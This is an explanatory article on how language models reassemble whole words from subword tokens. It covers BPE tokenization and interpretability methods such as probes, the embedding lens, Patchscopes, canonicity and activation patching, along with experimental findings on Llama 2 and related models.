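# How language models recover whole words from subword fragments

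## Why does a language model have to put words back together?

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each possible next token is. Tokens are the entries of a vocabulary that the developers fix before training, and each may be a whole word, part of a word, a character or a byte. Most common English words have their own token, but the tokenizer, the program that prepares text for the model, splits rarer words into fragments, which are tokens that cover only part of a word. A fragment often means nothing by itself, or means something unrelated to the word it came from, but the model still has to respond to the whole word. Researchers call the internal process that turns a series of fragments into a representation of the whole word detokenization, and they study it mainly by measuring or altering the numbers inside trained models.

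Nearly all of their measurements come from English text and open models of about 1 to 30 billion parameters, many released in 2023 and 2024. Larger models and other languages may behave differently.

### How a tokenizer cuts words

Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding (BPE), a compression algorithm from 1994. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it to text. Translation networks at that time had vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 words and could not handle a word outside the list. BPE avoids this problem by building its vocabulary up from single characters. It counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in a large body of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats. The developer sets the size of the vocabulary by choosing how many merges to run.

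In an example from Sennrich and colleagues, the text consists of the words "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider", with a marker at the end of each word. The algorithm first merges r with the end marker, then l and o into lo, then lo and w into low, and then e and the word-final r into a word-final er. To encode "lower", which is not in the text, the tokenizer splits it into letters and applies the same merges in the same order, producing low and er. Merges never cross a word boundary, so a frequent word can become a single token, but two neighbouring words cannot.

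"Lower" is a lucky case because both of its parts carry meaning. Sennrich and colleagues had reason to hope for such cases, because among 100 rare words in their German training data they counted 56 compounds and 21 names, and they judged that a translator could render most of the 100 from smaller units. But BPE only counts frequencies, so its cuts need not match units of meaning. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, give the example of "unhappiness", which a tokenizer might split into un, h and appiness. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, found worse splits in Llama 2, an open model family from Meta. "Northeastern" becomes n, ort, he, astern, so neither "north" nor "east" stays whole. "Patrolling" becomes pat and rolling, two English words unrelated to patrols. "Hawaii" takes two tokens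 with a capital letter (Hawai, i) and four without one (ha, w, ai, i), so the model receives two spellings of the same name as sequences that share only their final i.

Models with bigger vocabularies have fewer words to put back together. Llama 2 has about 32,000 tokens and Llama 3 about 128,000. Nemotron-3-Nano, a more recent open model, started with 131,072, and *In-Place Indic Tokenizer Expansion and Continual Pretraining of Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B* (2026) describes adding 32,000 more for eight Indian languages. But no vocabulary can hold every name, inflection and new word, and *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) still describes subword tokenization as near-universal.

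BPE is also deterministic, so the same word with the same surrounding spaces always yields the same tokens. This division is the word's canonical tokenization, and in ordinary use it is the only one the model receives, although the vocabulary allows many others. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) give the example of "cat", which can be encoded as a single token, as c and at, or as c, a and t. A string of n characters has n − 1 gaps, each of which can be cut or left uncut, so there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ possible divisions if the vocabulary contains all the pieces. For the twelve letters of "northeastern", that is 2,048.

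### What happens to a fragment inside the model

These models are transformers, networks made of a stack of similar layers. Much of the research on detokenization uses Llama 2-7B, which has 7 billion parameters and 32 layers.

The model first replaces each token with its embedding, a vector (list of numbers) taken from a table with one row per vocabulary entry. In Llama 2-7B, each embedding has 4,096 numbers. The fragment h has the same embedding in "unhappiness" as in any other word, so at this stage the vector at that position contains nothing specific to "unhappiness".

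From then on each token position has a running vector, the residual stream. The layers do not overwrite it. Each one computes something from the current vector and adds the result, and the vector that stands at a position after a given layer is the hidden state there. If $x_i$ is the vector at position $i$, a typical layer makes two additions:

$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + \mathrm{attention}(x_1, \dots, x_i), \qquad x_i \leftarrow x_i + \mathrm{feedforward}(x_i)$$

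(Models also rescale the vectors before each step, which the formulas leave out.)

Attention is the only part of a layer that moves information between positions. It consists of several heads that work side by side. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, write the operation out for GPT-2, an older model from OpenAI, and without a constant term it is

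$$\mathrm{attention}(x_1, \dots, x_i) = \sum_{h}\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{i,j,h}\, v_h(x_j)\, W_h^O$$

For each head $h$, the model scores how well position $i$ matches each position $j$ and turns the scores into weights $\alpha$ that add up to 1. It then takes the weighted average of the vectors $v_h(x_j)$ from each position and uses the matrix $W_h^O$ to convert this average into a vector that it can add to the residual stream. A head with a weight near 1 on the previous token in effect copies information from that token.

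The feed-forward layer, which many papers call the MLP or FFN, transforms the information at each position separately and cannot move information between positions. Only attention can move information about "un" to the position of "appiness".

### Why the last fragment matters

The condition $j \le i$ in the formula means that each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. Developers impose this limit because the model learns by predicting the next token, and it would not need to predict a token it already had access to.

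If a text begins with "unhappiness", the tokenizer might split the word into un, h and appiness at positions 1, 2 and 3. In the first layer, attention at position 1 can draw only on position 1, so the hidden state there depends only on un. Each later layer starts from the previous layer's hidden states under the same restriction, so the vectors at position 1 are identical for every word that the tokenizer begins with un. At position 2, they depend on un and h. Position 3 is the first where a hidden state can depend on all three fragments, so it is the first where the model could represent "unhappiness" as distinct from other words with the same beginning. Adding text before the word would not change this, because that text would be equally available at all three positions.

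This argument identifies the earliest position where a complete representation could form, but it doesn't show whether one forms there. The model can also draw on all three fragments at later positions, so it could in principle leave them separate and use each one when needed. Experiments show that a representation of the whole word usually does form at the last fragment, and Kaplan and colleagues make this result the centre of their account.

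Feucht and colleagues note an exception: the beginning is sometimes enough to predict the rest. After "The", "E" and "iff", a model may already have enough information to represent the Eiffel Tower. "Space" is much less predictive, since "Needle", "Jam" or "Station" could follow. A smaller complication is that only the next token shows whether a fragment was the last one. Llama's tokenizer attaches a space to the token after it, so at "astern" the model has received every letter of "northeastern" but no sign that the word is over.

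### What counts as a word

Most of these studies define a word as a string between two spaces. Feucht and colleagues divided Wikipedia articles this way and called the method naive. Tokenizer developers use the same definition when they measure fertility, the average number of tokens per word. The Nemotron paper defines fertility as the number of tokens divided by the number of strings between spaces.

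Defining a word as a string between spaces mostly works for English, although a comma counts as part of the word before it unless someone strips it off. German is harder. Sennrich and colleagues give the example of *Abwasserbehandlungsanlage*, which they translate as "sewage water treatment plant". Under this definition, a researcher would look for one recovered word in German and four in English for the same object. Chinese has no spaces between words, so the definition gives no words. Vietnamese puts spaces between syllables, so the definition splits its many words of two or more syllables.

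The languages where the definition fails are often ones that tokenizers split heavily. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that the tokenizer of GPT-2 and GPT-3 produces 3.19 tokens of simplified Chinese for every token of English, and 4.60 tokens of Vietnamese. GPT-4o's tokenizer lowers these figures to 1.26 and 1.50, but according to *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026), current open models still need several times as many tokens for many languages in non-Latin scripts as for English. OpenAI's tokenizers sometimes split even a single Chinese character, because a computer stores the character as several bytes and a token may hold only some of them. Models therefore probably have to do more detokenization in the languages that researchers have studied least.

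The definition can also be too narrow. "Neil Young" and "break a leg" contain spaces, but nobody can work out from the separate words that the first is a musician and the second wishes someone luck. Feucht and colleagues suspect that models treat such phrases much as they treat "northeastern", as entries in an inner lexicon that includes units missing from the tokenizer's list.

### Two kinds of test word

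Experimenters work with two kinds of material, and the difference affects what a result can mean.

A multi-token word, such as "northeastern" in Llama 2, has no token of its own, so the tokenizer always splits it. These are the words that actually need detokenization, and the model saw the same fragments in the same order during training. They are harder to study because the vocabulary has no vector for "northeastern" to compare with the hidden state at the final fragment, "astern". A researcher has to test indirectly whether that state represents the word, for instance by getting the model to repeat it.

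An artificial split starts from a word that the tokenizer keeps whole. Kaplan and colleagues randomly divided single-token words of more than three characters into two to five pieces, cutting "cats" into "ca" and "ts", for example. Busigin and Pinter cut "table" into "ta" and "ble". The intact word provides a reference, because the experimenter can run it through the same model and compare its hidden state with that of the split word at each layer. For this reason, Busigin and Pinter use only single-token words, with a pool of 8,933 English words for Llama 2-7B.

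Artificial splits give little information about rare words, because the words that have their own token are mostly frequent ones. And since BPE is deterministic, the model has almost never seen "ta" followed by "ble" as a spelling of "table". Zheng and colleagues found signs that models process such input as if it contained spelling mistakes. Success with an artificial split is therefore good evidence that the model can assemble a word from unfamiliar parts. It is weaker evidence about how the model handles "northeastern", because the model could have learned that particular combination of tokens. A failure may only reflect how odd the input was.

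In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) take artificial splitting to its limit by feeding a model whole questions split into single characters. Each canonical token then corresponds to a run of characters, and the input doesn't mark where one run ends and the next begins.

### Where the idea of detokenization comes from

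Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) introduced the term "de-tokenization" in *Softmax Linear Units*, a study by the AI company Anthropic that was mainly about changing the feed-forward layers to make individual units, or neurons, easier to interpret. While browsing the results, they found neurons in early layers that responded to whole words, such as one that became active at "ing" when the previous token was "Trend". They called this de-tokenization. Near the output they found the reverse, which they called "re-tokenization". One neuron there became active at "st" and made "rag" more likely as the next token, which helps the model write "stragglers" piece by piece. They picked these examples informally and described the overall pattern, in which early layers assemble words and late layers split them up again, as very preliminary.

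Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, turned the observation into the first step of a general scheme, the stages-of-inference hypothesis. They took models of 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters from the GPT-2, Pythia and Phi families, and deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones. The models generally kept 72 to 95% of their prediction accuracy, but interfering with the first layer was catastrophic. From this and other measurements they proposed that a model passes through four stages:

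1. Detokenization: the model uses nearby tokens to turn raw token vectors into coherent entities.
2. Feature engineering: it builds up further information about those entities, with little progress yet towards a prediction.
3. Prediction ensembling: many components together convert this information into candidates for the next token.
4. Residual sharpening: the last layers remove what is no longer useful and narrow the candidates down.

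Lad and colleagues also measured how much attention goes to the five preceding tokens in the detokenization stage, and found that it is highest in the early layers. This would be expected if the model were joining fragments there, but nearby context has other uses too. The damage from deleting the first layer is also ambiguous, because they treat that layer as an extension of the embedding, without which the rest of the network receives input unlike any in its training. They relied on earlier work for the claim that models combine the tokens of one word, and warned that the boundaries between the stages are fuzzy and that more than one stage can run at the same time.

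The meaning of "detokenization" has shifted. Elhage and colleagues also used it for neurons that distinguish the German "die" from the English "die", and Lad and colleagues included the joining of a first name to a last name. Kaplan and colleagues narrowed it to words, which made it possible to test on thousands of cases.

Does the hidden state of a word's last fragment contain the whole word? If so, how do attention and the feed-forward layers build it? Answering both questions would not show whether the model uses the word in its computation. Yang and colleagues point out that a word could be recoverable from the hidden states only as a by-product, while the model's answer depends on something else.

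## How can one test whether a hidden state contains a word?

A hidden state in Llama 2-7B is a list of 4,096 numbers, and nothing in the list indicates which of them, if any, represent a word. Researchers compare the state with something they can already interpret, such as the states of other words, the rows of the embedding table, or the text the model writes when given the state as input. Most of the evidence on detokenization comes from six tests of this kind, which differ in how much a positive result proves and in how they can go wrong.

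### Telling words from nonwords

Kaplan and colleagues began with a classifier, a program that sorted hidden states into words and nonwords. They took 10,000 English words that Llama 2's tokenizer splits into two to four fragments, and made nonwords by shuffling the fragments. They kept final fragments, such as the "ing" of "directing", at the end, because otherwise the classifier could have succeeded just by detecting misplaced endings.

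They ran all the items through Llama 2-7B and recorded the hidden state at the last fragment. For each layer, the classifier stored the states of 80% of the items with their labels. To label a new state $h$, it found the four stored states $h'$ at the smallest distance

$$\lVert h - h' \rVert = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_k (h_k - h'_k)^2}$$

and took the label that most of them had. Guessing would be right half the time. The classifier was close to that level in the first layers and reached 89% at layer 13.

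One possible explanation is that the fragments of real words occurred together more often in the model's training data. Kaplan and colleagues checked this by repeating the test at the second-to-last fragment of words with three or more fragments. The fragments up to that point also occur together regularly, but they don't yet complete the word, and accuracy reached only 61%. The check is useful but imperfect, because the model has received one fewer fragment at that point and so has less evidence of any kind.

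Even a perfect score would not show which word a hidden state contains. The classifier has only two possible outputs, while picking one word out of 10,000 takes more than 13 yes-or-no answers. A state could indicate that its fragments belong together without indicating which word they form. The classifier's mistakes also fit this reading. It accepted "nonwith" as a word, probably because the parts look right, and rejected "Unitarianism".

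### Predicting a token with a linear probe

A probe is a small model that a researcher trains to predict some property from hidden states, while the language model itself stays fixed. Feucht and colleagues used linear probes, which multiply the state by a single matrix $W$ to get one score for each entry $v$ of the vocabulary $V$. The entry with the highest score is the prediction:

$$\hat{t} = \arg\max_{v \in V}\, (W h)_v$$

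They trained a separate probe for each layer and for each of five targets: the token at the state's own position, the three tokens before it and the one after it. At the last token of "northeastern", which is split into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", the probe for the current token should output "astern" and the probe for the previous token should output "he". They trained the probes on a sample of 428,000 tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text.

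A correct prediction shows that one matrix can extract that fragment's identity from the state. It doesn't show that the model has formed the word, because a state could hold four fragments without combining them. The probe also can't output "northeastern", which isn't in the vocabulary.

Feucht and colleagues were more interested in drops in the probe's accuracy from one layer to the next, which they call erasure. A drop is harder to interpret than a success, because the information may be gone or may have taken a form that the probe can't read. They found evidence against one explanation, that the probes had seen too few names and rare words in training. Sequences with and without the effect were about equally rare in the training sample, with a median count of zero for both, and the first and middle tokens of the same names showed no comparable drop.

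### Control tasks

More generally, a probe's high accuracy may reflect the probe's own ability to learn more than the way the model represents language. For Llama 2, the matrix $W$ contains about 131 million adjustable numbers (32,000 × 4,096), which gives the probe a large capacity to learn the task itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) points out that if a state preserves all the information in the input, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it.

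Their remedy is the control task. They worked with part-of-speech tagging, where the probe has to label each word as a noun, a verb and so on, from a list of 45 tags. For the control, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. "Dog" might always count as an adverb. No linguistic knowledge helps with this task, so the probe has to memorize the tag of each word. They then defined

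$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

On ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one extra layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes did almost equally well on real tags, but the larger one could learn almost any labelling, so its success is much weaker evidence about ELMo.

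*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as the answer to this problem, but other work has questioned it. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a different kind of probe, which scored 74.48% on random tags. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although the paper's other experiments had suggested the opposite. The paper traces the conflict to the assumption that hidden states cannot contain the information needed for a random task. In one sense they always can, because the random tag depends only on the word, so any state that identifies the word contains everything the probe needs.

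This objection matters a great deal for detokenization, where the probe should identify the token. Suppose a researcher gave each vocabulary entry a random new number and trained the probe to predict the new numbers. Reordering the rows of $W$ would make the probe exactly as accurate on this task as on the original one, so selectivity would be about zero even if the states identified every token perfectly.

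A useful control has to rule out the particular shortcut that a probe might take. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a probe could rely on a state's position in a chain of reasoning, so one of the controls shuffled the true labels only among states at the same position. All 50 real probes in the main analysis still did better than their controls. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how briefly one can describe the labels given the states, which according to the paper removes the need to tune the probe.

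Feucht and colleagues tested their probes on text outside the training sample, so high accuracy is good evidence that the hidden state contains the token's identity. Most claims about when a word forms rely on comparing layers, but these comparisons are less reliable because the best layer can depend on the measure. Hewitt and Liang found that the linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

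### The input-embedding lens

A lens needs no training, because it uses a matrix that the model already has. The usual version is the logit lens, which goes back to a 2020 blog post by a writer called nostalgebraist. At the end of the network, the model multiplies the last hidden state by an output matrix $W_U$ to score every possible next token. The logit lens applies the same step to a state $h$ from an earlier layer. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, write it as

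$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\, h)$$

where softmax turns the scores into probabilities without changing their order.

For detokenization this is the wrong matrix. The output matrix gives the model's guess about the *next* token, and a researcher wants to know which word has just ended. Kaplan and colleagues therefore replaced $W_U$ with the input embedding matrix $W_E$, whose rows $e_v$ are the token embeddings. The reading is the entry with the highest score:

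$$\hat{v} = \arg\max_{v \in V}\; e_v \cdot h$$

This example uses invented vectors of three numbers instead of 4,096. The experimenter splits "cats" into "ca" and "ts", then reads the hidden state at "ts" twice, once at the start and once after several layers have added to it.

| Token | Input embedding | Score at the start, h = (0, 1, 2) | Score several layers later, h = (2, 2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
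| cats | (2, 1, 0) | 1 | **6** |
| dogs | (2, −1, 0) | −1 | 2 |
| ts | (0, 1, 2) | **5** | 4 |
| sleep | (−1, 0, 1) | 2 | −1 |

The 6 is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two vectors, 2×2 + 1×2 + 0×1. At the start the state is just the embedding of "ts", so the lens gives "ts". Later it gives "cats", although the model never received that token. If the output matrix has the row (1, 1, 1) for "sleep" and (0, −1, 1) for "cats", the ordinary logit lens gives the later state a score of 5 for "sleep" and −1 for "cats", because "sleep" is a likely next word. Both readings are correct, since the first lens measures which word the state contains and the logit lens measures which word is likely to come next.

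The score also depends on the embedding's length. If the vector for "ts" were twice as long, (0, 2, 4), its later score would be 8 and the lens would give "ts" again, even though the vector's direction was the same. Cosine similarity avoids this by dividing the score by the lengths of both vectors. Kaplan and colleagues repeated a version of their experiment with cosine similarity and got nearly the same curve over the layers, so vector length probably doesn't explain their results.

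The lens is very unlikely to return the right word out of about 32,000 entries by chance, so a positive result is much more specific than the classifier's. But the lens, like the probe, can only return vocabulary entries, so researchers use it on artificially split words. A negative result is also weak evidence that the word is absent, since the middle layers may represent a word along different directions from the embedding table.

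In models with tied embeddings, one matrix serves for both input and output, so the two lenses are the same calculation. Yang and colleagues note that the Gemma 2 models they tested use tied embeddings. In such models, a reading of "cats" could mean either that the word has just ended or that the model predicts it next. The context usually makes one of these more plausible, but the lens doesn't distinguish them.

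### Patchscopes

For words without a token, Kaplan and colleagues used a method from Ghandeharioun and colleagues, in which the model itself puts the hidden state into words. It takes two runs of the model:

1. Run the model on a text that contains the word, and save the hidden state $h$ at the last fragment after some layer.
2. Start a new run with the prompt "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)", and put $h$ in place of the vector at X.
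3. Let the model continue writing, and check whether it produces all the fragments of the word in order.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues write the replacement as $\bar{h}_{i^*}^{\ell^*} \leftarrow f(h_i^{\ell})$. The state from position $i$ and layer $\ell$ of the first run replaces the vector at position $i^*$ and layer $\ell^*$ of the second. The function $f$ can convert the vector if the two places use different formats. Kaplan and colleagues inserted the state at the input, where the model normally receives a token's embedding.

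The second prompt contains nothing else from the original text, so if the model writes n, ort, he, astern, everything specific to "northeastern" must have come through that single vector. Unlike the lens, the method isn't limited to a list of possible answers.

However, Ghandeharioun and colleagues warn that the layers after the replacement can add information of their own. A success therefore shows only that the model can get from the vector to the word, not that the vector contained the whole word. Suppose the state held "astern" and a faint trace of an initial n. A model that knows English well might still arrive at "northeastern", since few words fit. The same study gives an example of this kind of filling-in. The model was prompted to describe the state at the last token of "Alexander the Great", taken from successive layers. It first described Great Britain, then the Great Depression,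 and only at later layers Alexander. The early answers are reasonable guesses from the word "Great" alone.

The results across layers count against the simplest version of this worry. If the ending were usually enough, the test would already work in the first layers, where the state contains little besides the last fragment. Kaplan and colleagues found that success rises steeply only around layer 3 or 4, so the state must have gained information by then, though it could still be a partial clue that the model completes. A more direct check would be to take the state at "astern" from a text where unrelated fragments come before it and count how often the model still writes "northeastern".

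A failure to repeat the word is also ambiguous. The model was never trained with a vector from layer 7 in place of an embedding, so it may fail to repeat a word that the vector does contain.

### Canonicity

Busigin and Pinter compare artificial splits such as ta|ble with the intact word. Canonicity is the cosine similarity between the hidden states at the last position of the two runs:

$$\text{canonicity} = \frac{h_{\text{split}} \cdot h_{\text{whole}}}{\lVert h_{\text{split}} \rVert\, \lVert h_{\text{whole}} \rVert}$$

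They measure it at layer $n-2$. In Llama 2-7B, whose 32 layers they number from 0 to 31, this is layer 30. Most of the computation is done by then, but the final layer, which changes the state sharply to prepare the next-token prediction, has not yet run.

Busigin and Pinter checked whether canonicity was related to the model's predictions. They sorted their splits by canonicity into five equal groups. The most likely next token was the same after the split word as after the whole word in 78% of cases in the top fifth, where canonicity averaged 0.97, but in only 24% in the bottom fifth, where it averaged 0.65. They also measured how far the two next-token probability distributions differed, using the KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. It was 0.09 in the top fifth and 1.86 in the bottom fifth.

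Two ways of splitting "advanced" show what a low value means in practice. After ad|vanced, the model's predictions are almost the same as after the whole word, with continuations such as "technology". After advance|d, it predicts "raft" and "iet", seemingly because it treats the final d as the start of a new word, "draft" or "diet". Similarly, sh|own works, but show|n leads to "ights", as in "nights". Oddly, the splits that respect English grammar fail here. Busigin and Pinter chose these examples from extreme cases, so the examples don't show how common the problem is.

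The figures also show that canonicity can't be read as a percentage of success, since the predictions in the group with a value of 0.65 mostly don't match. States of different words are far from perpendicular. When Busigin and Pinter compared badly reconstructed splits with the whole form of a *different* word that shared a fragment, the average cosine was about 0.43.

The agreement with behaviour is also not very surprising, because the model has almost finished by layer 30, and two nearly identical states at that point will usually lead to similar predictions. The check establishes that canonicity tracks what the model goes on to do. It is weaker evidence that the state represents a *word*, because much of the state may concern the next token so late in the network.

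Canonicity's biggest limitation is that it takes the model's own state for the whole word as correct. If the model represents a word poorly, a split that reproduces that poor representation still scores high. Busigin and Pinter acknowledge that the measure also counts a split as a partial failure when the split leads to a different state that works equally well. Like the lens, canonicity cannot be applied to multi-token words.

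### The word recovery score

When Yang and colleagues feed a model text as single characters, they want one number for how many of the usual tokens it has reassembled. At each position they apply the input-embedding lens and keep the five highest-scoring entries instead of only the best one. If $T$ is the set of canonical tokens in the text and $P$ is the set of all entries that appear among the top five at any position, the score for that layer is

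$$R = \frac{|T \cap P|}{|T|}$$

For the text "natural gas", $T$ = {natural, gas}. The model receives eleven characters, including the space, and each has five readings, so $P$ can have up to 55 members. Suppose that at an early layer the readings at the letter l are "natural", "nature", "naturally", "neutral" and "al", and "gas" doesn't appear at any character. Then $T \cap P$ = {natural} and $R$ = 1/2. If "gas" appears among the readings at the letter s a few layers later, $R$ rises to 2/2.

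But the formula does not account for *where* a reading appears. Suppose "gas" appears only at the l of "natural", because the model predicts it as the next word, and never at g, a or s. The score is still 2/2, although the model has put together only one of the words. This can easily happen in models with tied embeddings, where the lens also picks up predictions. Longer texts make false matches more likely, since every extra character adds as many as five more chances of a match.

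Yang and colleagues recognized that pooling the positions could inflate the score, so they also tried a stricter version that counts a token only if it appears at one of its own characters. In the example, this gives 1/2. On their real data, the stricter scores were slightly lower, but the order of the models and the shape of the curves over the layers stayed the same. They also varied the number of readings per position from 1 to 20 for one model, Gemma-2-9B. More readings gave higher scores throughout, but recovery began at about the same layer. The layer where recovery begins is therefore a fairly reliable result, but a score means little unless one knows the number of readings per position.

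The score also includes some canonical tokens, such as a question mark, that are already single characters, so the model has nothing to recover. The tokens in $T$ are also not always whole words. For a text containing "northeastern", a perfect score would mean that the model had recovered the tokens n, ort, he and astern, but it would not show whether the model had combined them.

### Does the model use what a test can read?

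All six tests can show that information is available in a hidden state, but none shows that the model uses it there. A word can remain in the residual stream because no later layer has removed it. A probe or lens has access to all 4,096 numbers, while the model's later layers respond only to what their weights pick out. With Patchscopes, the model does read the vector, but in a prompt about repeating words, which proves that the model *can* use the vector without showing that it did so in the original text.

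To find out what a vector does, a researcher has to change it and observe the result. The most common technique is activation patching, which copies an internal vector from one run of a model into another. Busigin and Pinter apply it to pairs of splits such as po|or, which the model reconstructs well as "poor", and err|or, which it fails to reconstruct as "error":

1. Run the model on po|or (the source) and save its internal vectors.
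2. Run it on err|or (the target), but replace one vector at the position of "or" with the saved vector from the same place.
3. Let the rest of the run continue normally, and measure how far the result has moved towards "poor".

Both runs have the same token, "or", at the position of the change. If the target run now behaves as if it had received "poor", the copied vector must have carried information about "po". To make results comparable, Busigin and Pinter express the effect as a share of the difference between the two untouched runs. For any measure $m$,

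$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{target}}}{m_{\text{source}} - m_{\text{target}}}$$

In one experiment, $m$ was how often the most likely next token matched the one after the whole source word. Before any intervention, they matched in 3.5% of target runs and 60.4% of source runs. When the researchers copied the output of a single early attention layer from the source run into the target run, the target figure rose to 27.6%, closing 42% of the gap. Copying the same layer's output from an unrelated word closed only 1% of the gap, so the effect came from the content of the vector and not from the disturbance. Canonicity moved by a similar share. This is stronger support for canonicity as a measure than its correlation with predictions, because the researchers caused the change themselves.

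Patching shows that a vector can change the model's output, but not that the model needs it, since the same information may also reach the output by another route. One can test need by deleting the information and checking whether the model performs worse. However, *Refit the Probe* (2026) cautions in its subtitle that "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test". Removing the direction that a lens or probe associates with "cats" removes only one trace of the word. If the model performs as well as before, it may never have used the word, or it may have a second copy of it in the other 4,095 dimensions.

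## How often can the whole word be read out, and when does it fail?

In Llama 2-7B, researchers can recover most English words from the hidden state at the last fragment, but the success rate depends heavily on the kind of word and on how they read the hidden state. Most of the figures come from experiments that Kaplan and colleagues posted in 2024 and presented at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2025.

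| Material | Test | Best layers | Success at the best layers | Success in at least one layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words and shuffled nonwords | Classifier | 13 | 89% (guessing gives 50%) | not applicable |
| Artificial splits | Input-embedding lens | about 15 | over 80% | 93.2% |
| Words with a typo | Input-embedding lens | about 15 | about 40% | 66% |
| Multi-token words | Patchscopes | 5 to 7 | 64% | 77.4% |

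The last column counts a word if the test succeeds at any of the 32 layers. Its values are higher than those in the previous column because words become readable at different depths. Most need only three to five layers, but some need up to 15.

### The experiments on Llama 2-7B

Kaplan and colleagues drew the classifier's 10,000 words from Project Gutenberg books. Just over half had two fragments, and most of the others had three. Words and nonwords began to separate at layer 2, and accuracy was high and stable from layer 6 to layer 20.

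Nonwords made by shuffling fragments might be so strange that they are easy to detect. To check this, the researchers repeated the test with the ARC Nonword Database, a collection of invented words that look plausible to people. Accuracy rose, and they concluded that the shuffled nonwords were harder to tell from real words. The shuffled nonwords consist of the same fragments as the real words, while the ARC nonwords don't, so the classifier may have done better on the ARC list partly by detecting which fragments occur.

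The words for the artificial splits came from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and the model received the 100 tokens before each word in its article as context. The lens began to return the original word after layer 4, did so with high accuracy from layer 8, and was right more than 80% of the time at about layer 15.

The rates were only slightly lower when the researchers left out the preceding text, which could have made some of these words easy to guess. The model must therefore get most of its information from the fragments themselves.

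The typo experiment used words with two neighbouring letters swapped, one letter deleted or one inserted. "Development" could become "develpoment", which Llama 2's tokenizer splits into de, vel, p and oment, or "develfopment", which becomes dev, elf, op and ment. At the best layer, the lens returned the correctly spelled word for about 40% of the words, half the success rate without typos. The model therefore can't depend entirely on an exact match between a sequence of fragments and a stored word, since the fragments in the input no longer spell the word.

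For the multi-token words, the researchers used the same articles and amount of context, and read the hidden states with Patchscopes. With states from layers 5 to 7, the model repeated 64% of the words correctly. It failed to repeat 22.6% of the words with states from any layer.

### Other models and languages

Kaplan and colleagues repeated the experiments on Llama 3-8B, Mistral-7B and Yi-6B, three other open models of similar size. In all three, the rates rise over the first layers, peak around the middle and then fall. The models differ mainly in how high the rates peak. Llama 3 and Mistral do better than Llama 2 on typos and multi-token words, and Llama 3 and Yi recover more multi-token words in at least one layer.

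The researchers suggest the stronger models may have more capacity and larger inner lexicons. Capacity can't be the whole explanation, because Yi-6B has fewer parameters than Llama 2-7B. More training text could also produce this result, but they didn't test that. The models also weren't tested on the same words, since each has its own tokenizer. Llama 3's vocabulary has about four times as many tokens as Llama 2's, so the words it splits are probably rarer. If so, the comparison understates Llama 3's advantage.

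Evidence from newer models is scarcer and less direct. *Defragmenting Language Models* applies Patchscopes to Qwen3-30B-A3B, TinyAya and several Qwen3.5 models, in fourteen languages from English to Burmese. Its aim was to find words worth adding to the tokenizer's vocabulary, so it mainly reports token savings and task scores, not retrieval rates. However, the savings depend on how many words and parts of words Patchscopes recovers. Across four low-resource languages, savings generally rose as the Qwen3.5 models grew from 0.8 to 9 billion parameters, except in the 4-billion-parameter model. This suggests that larger models detokenize more.

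The same study used the recovered hidden states to build embeddings for the new words. This worked poorly in languages that the model doesn't officially support, such as Amharic and Scottish Gaelic. According to the study, the model has weaker representations of words in these languages because it had little training in them.

*Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) tested artificial splits outside English, though on whole sentences. It measured how well three models' representations could match sentences with their translations when only the tokenization changed. All three models were less accurate when the text was split randomly or into single characters than with the canonical tokenization. Thai was the most sensitive language. Yoruba scored poorly with every tokenization, so the way of splitting can't be the main problem there. These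 results show that unusual splits lower accuracy in many languages, but the test didn't measure how often a model recovers individual words.

### Why do multi-token words peak earlier?

Patchscopes reads multi-token words best at layers 5 to 7, while the lens reads artificially split words best at about layer 15. The model may assemble familiar combinations of fragments faster than unfamiliar ones, but the two experiments also used different reading methods, and that difference alone could produce a gap of this size.

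The lens finds a word only when the hidden state lines up with that word's input embedding. Patchscopes instead runs the hidden state through all the model's layers a second time, which can complete processing that was unfinished when the researcher saved the state.

An experiment by Busigin and Pinter supports this explanation. They used activation patching to copy the hidden state at the last fragment from a well-reconstructed artificial split into a badly reconstructed one. Copying the state after layer 2 was enough to close 80% of the gap for splits of two fragments, while splits of six fragments needed the state after layer 6. Most of the information that identifies an artificially split word is therefore at the last fragment long before layer 15, where the lens is most successful. By this measure, the information is available about as early as it is for multi-token words under Patchscopes.

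Multi-token items don't have to peak early, which is another reason to be careful with peak layers. In *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025) decoded names of people, places and organizations from single hidden states and got their best results from the middle layers. Their method was similar to Patchscopes but used a trained prompt. They used other models and tested only names, so the layer numbers aren't directly comparable.

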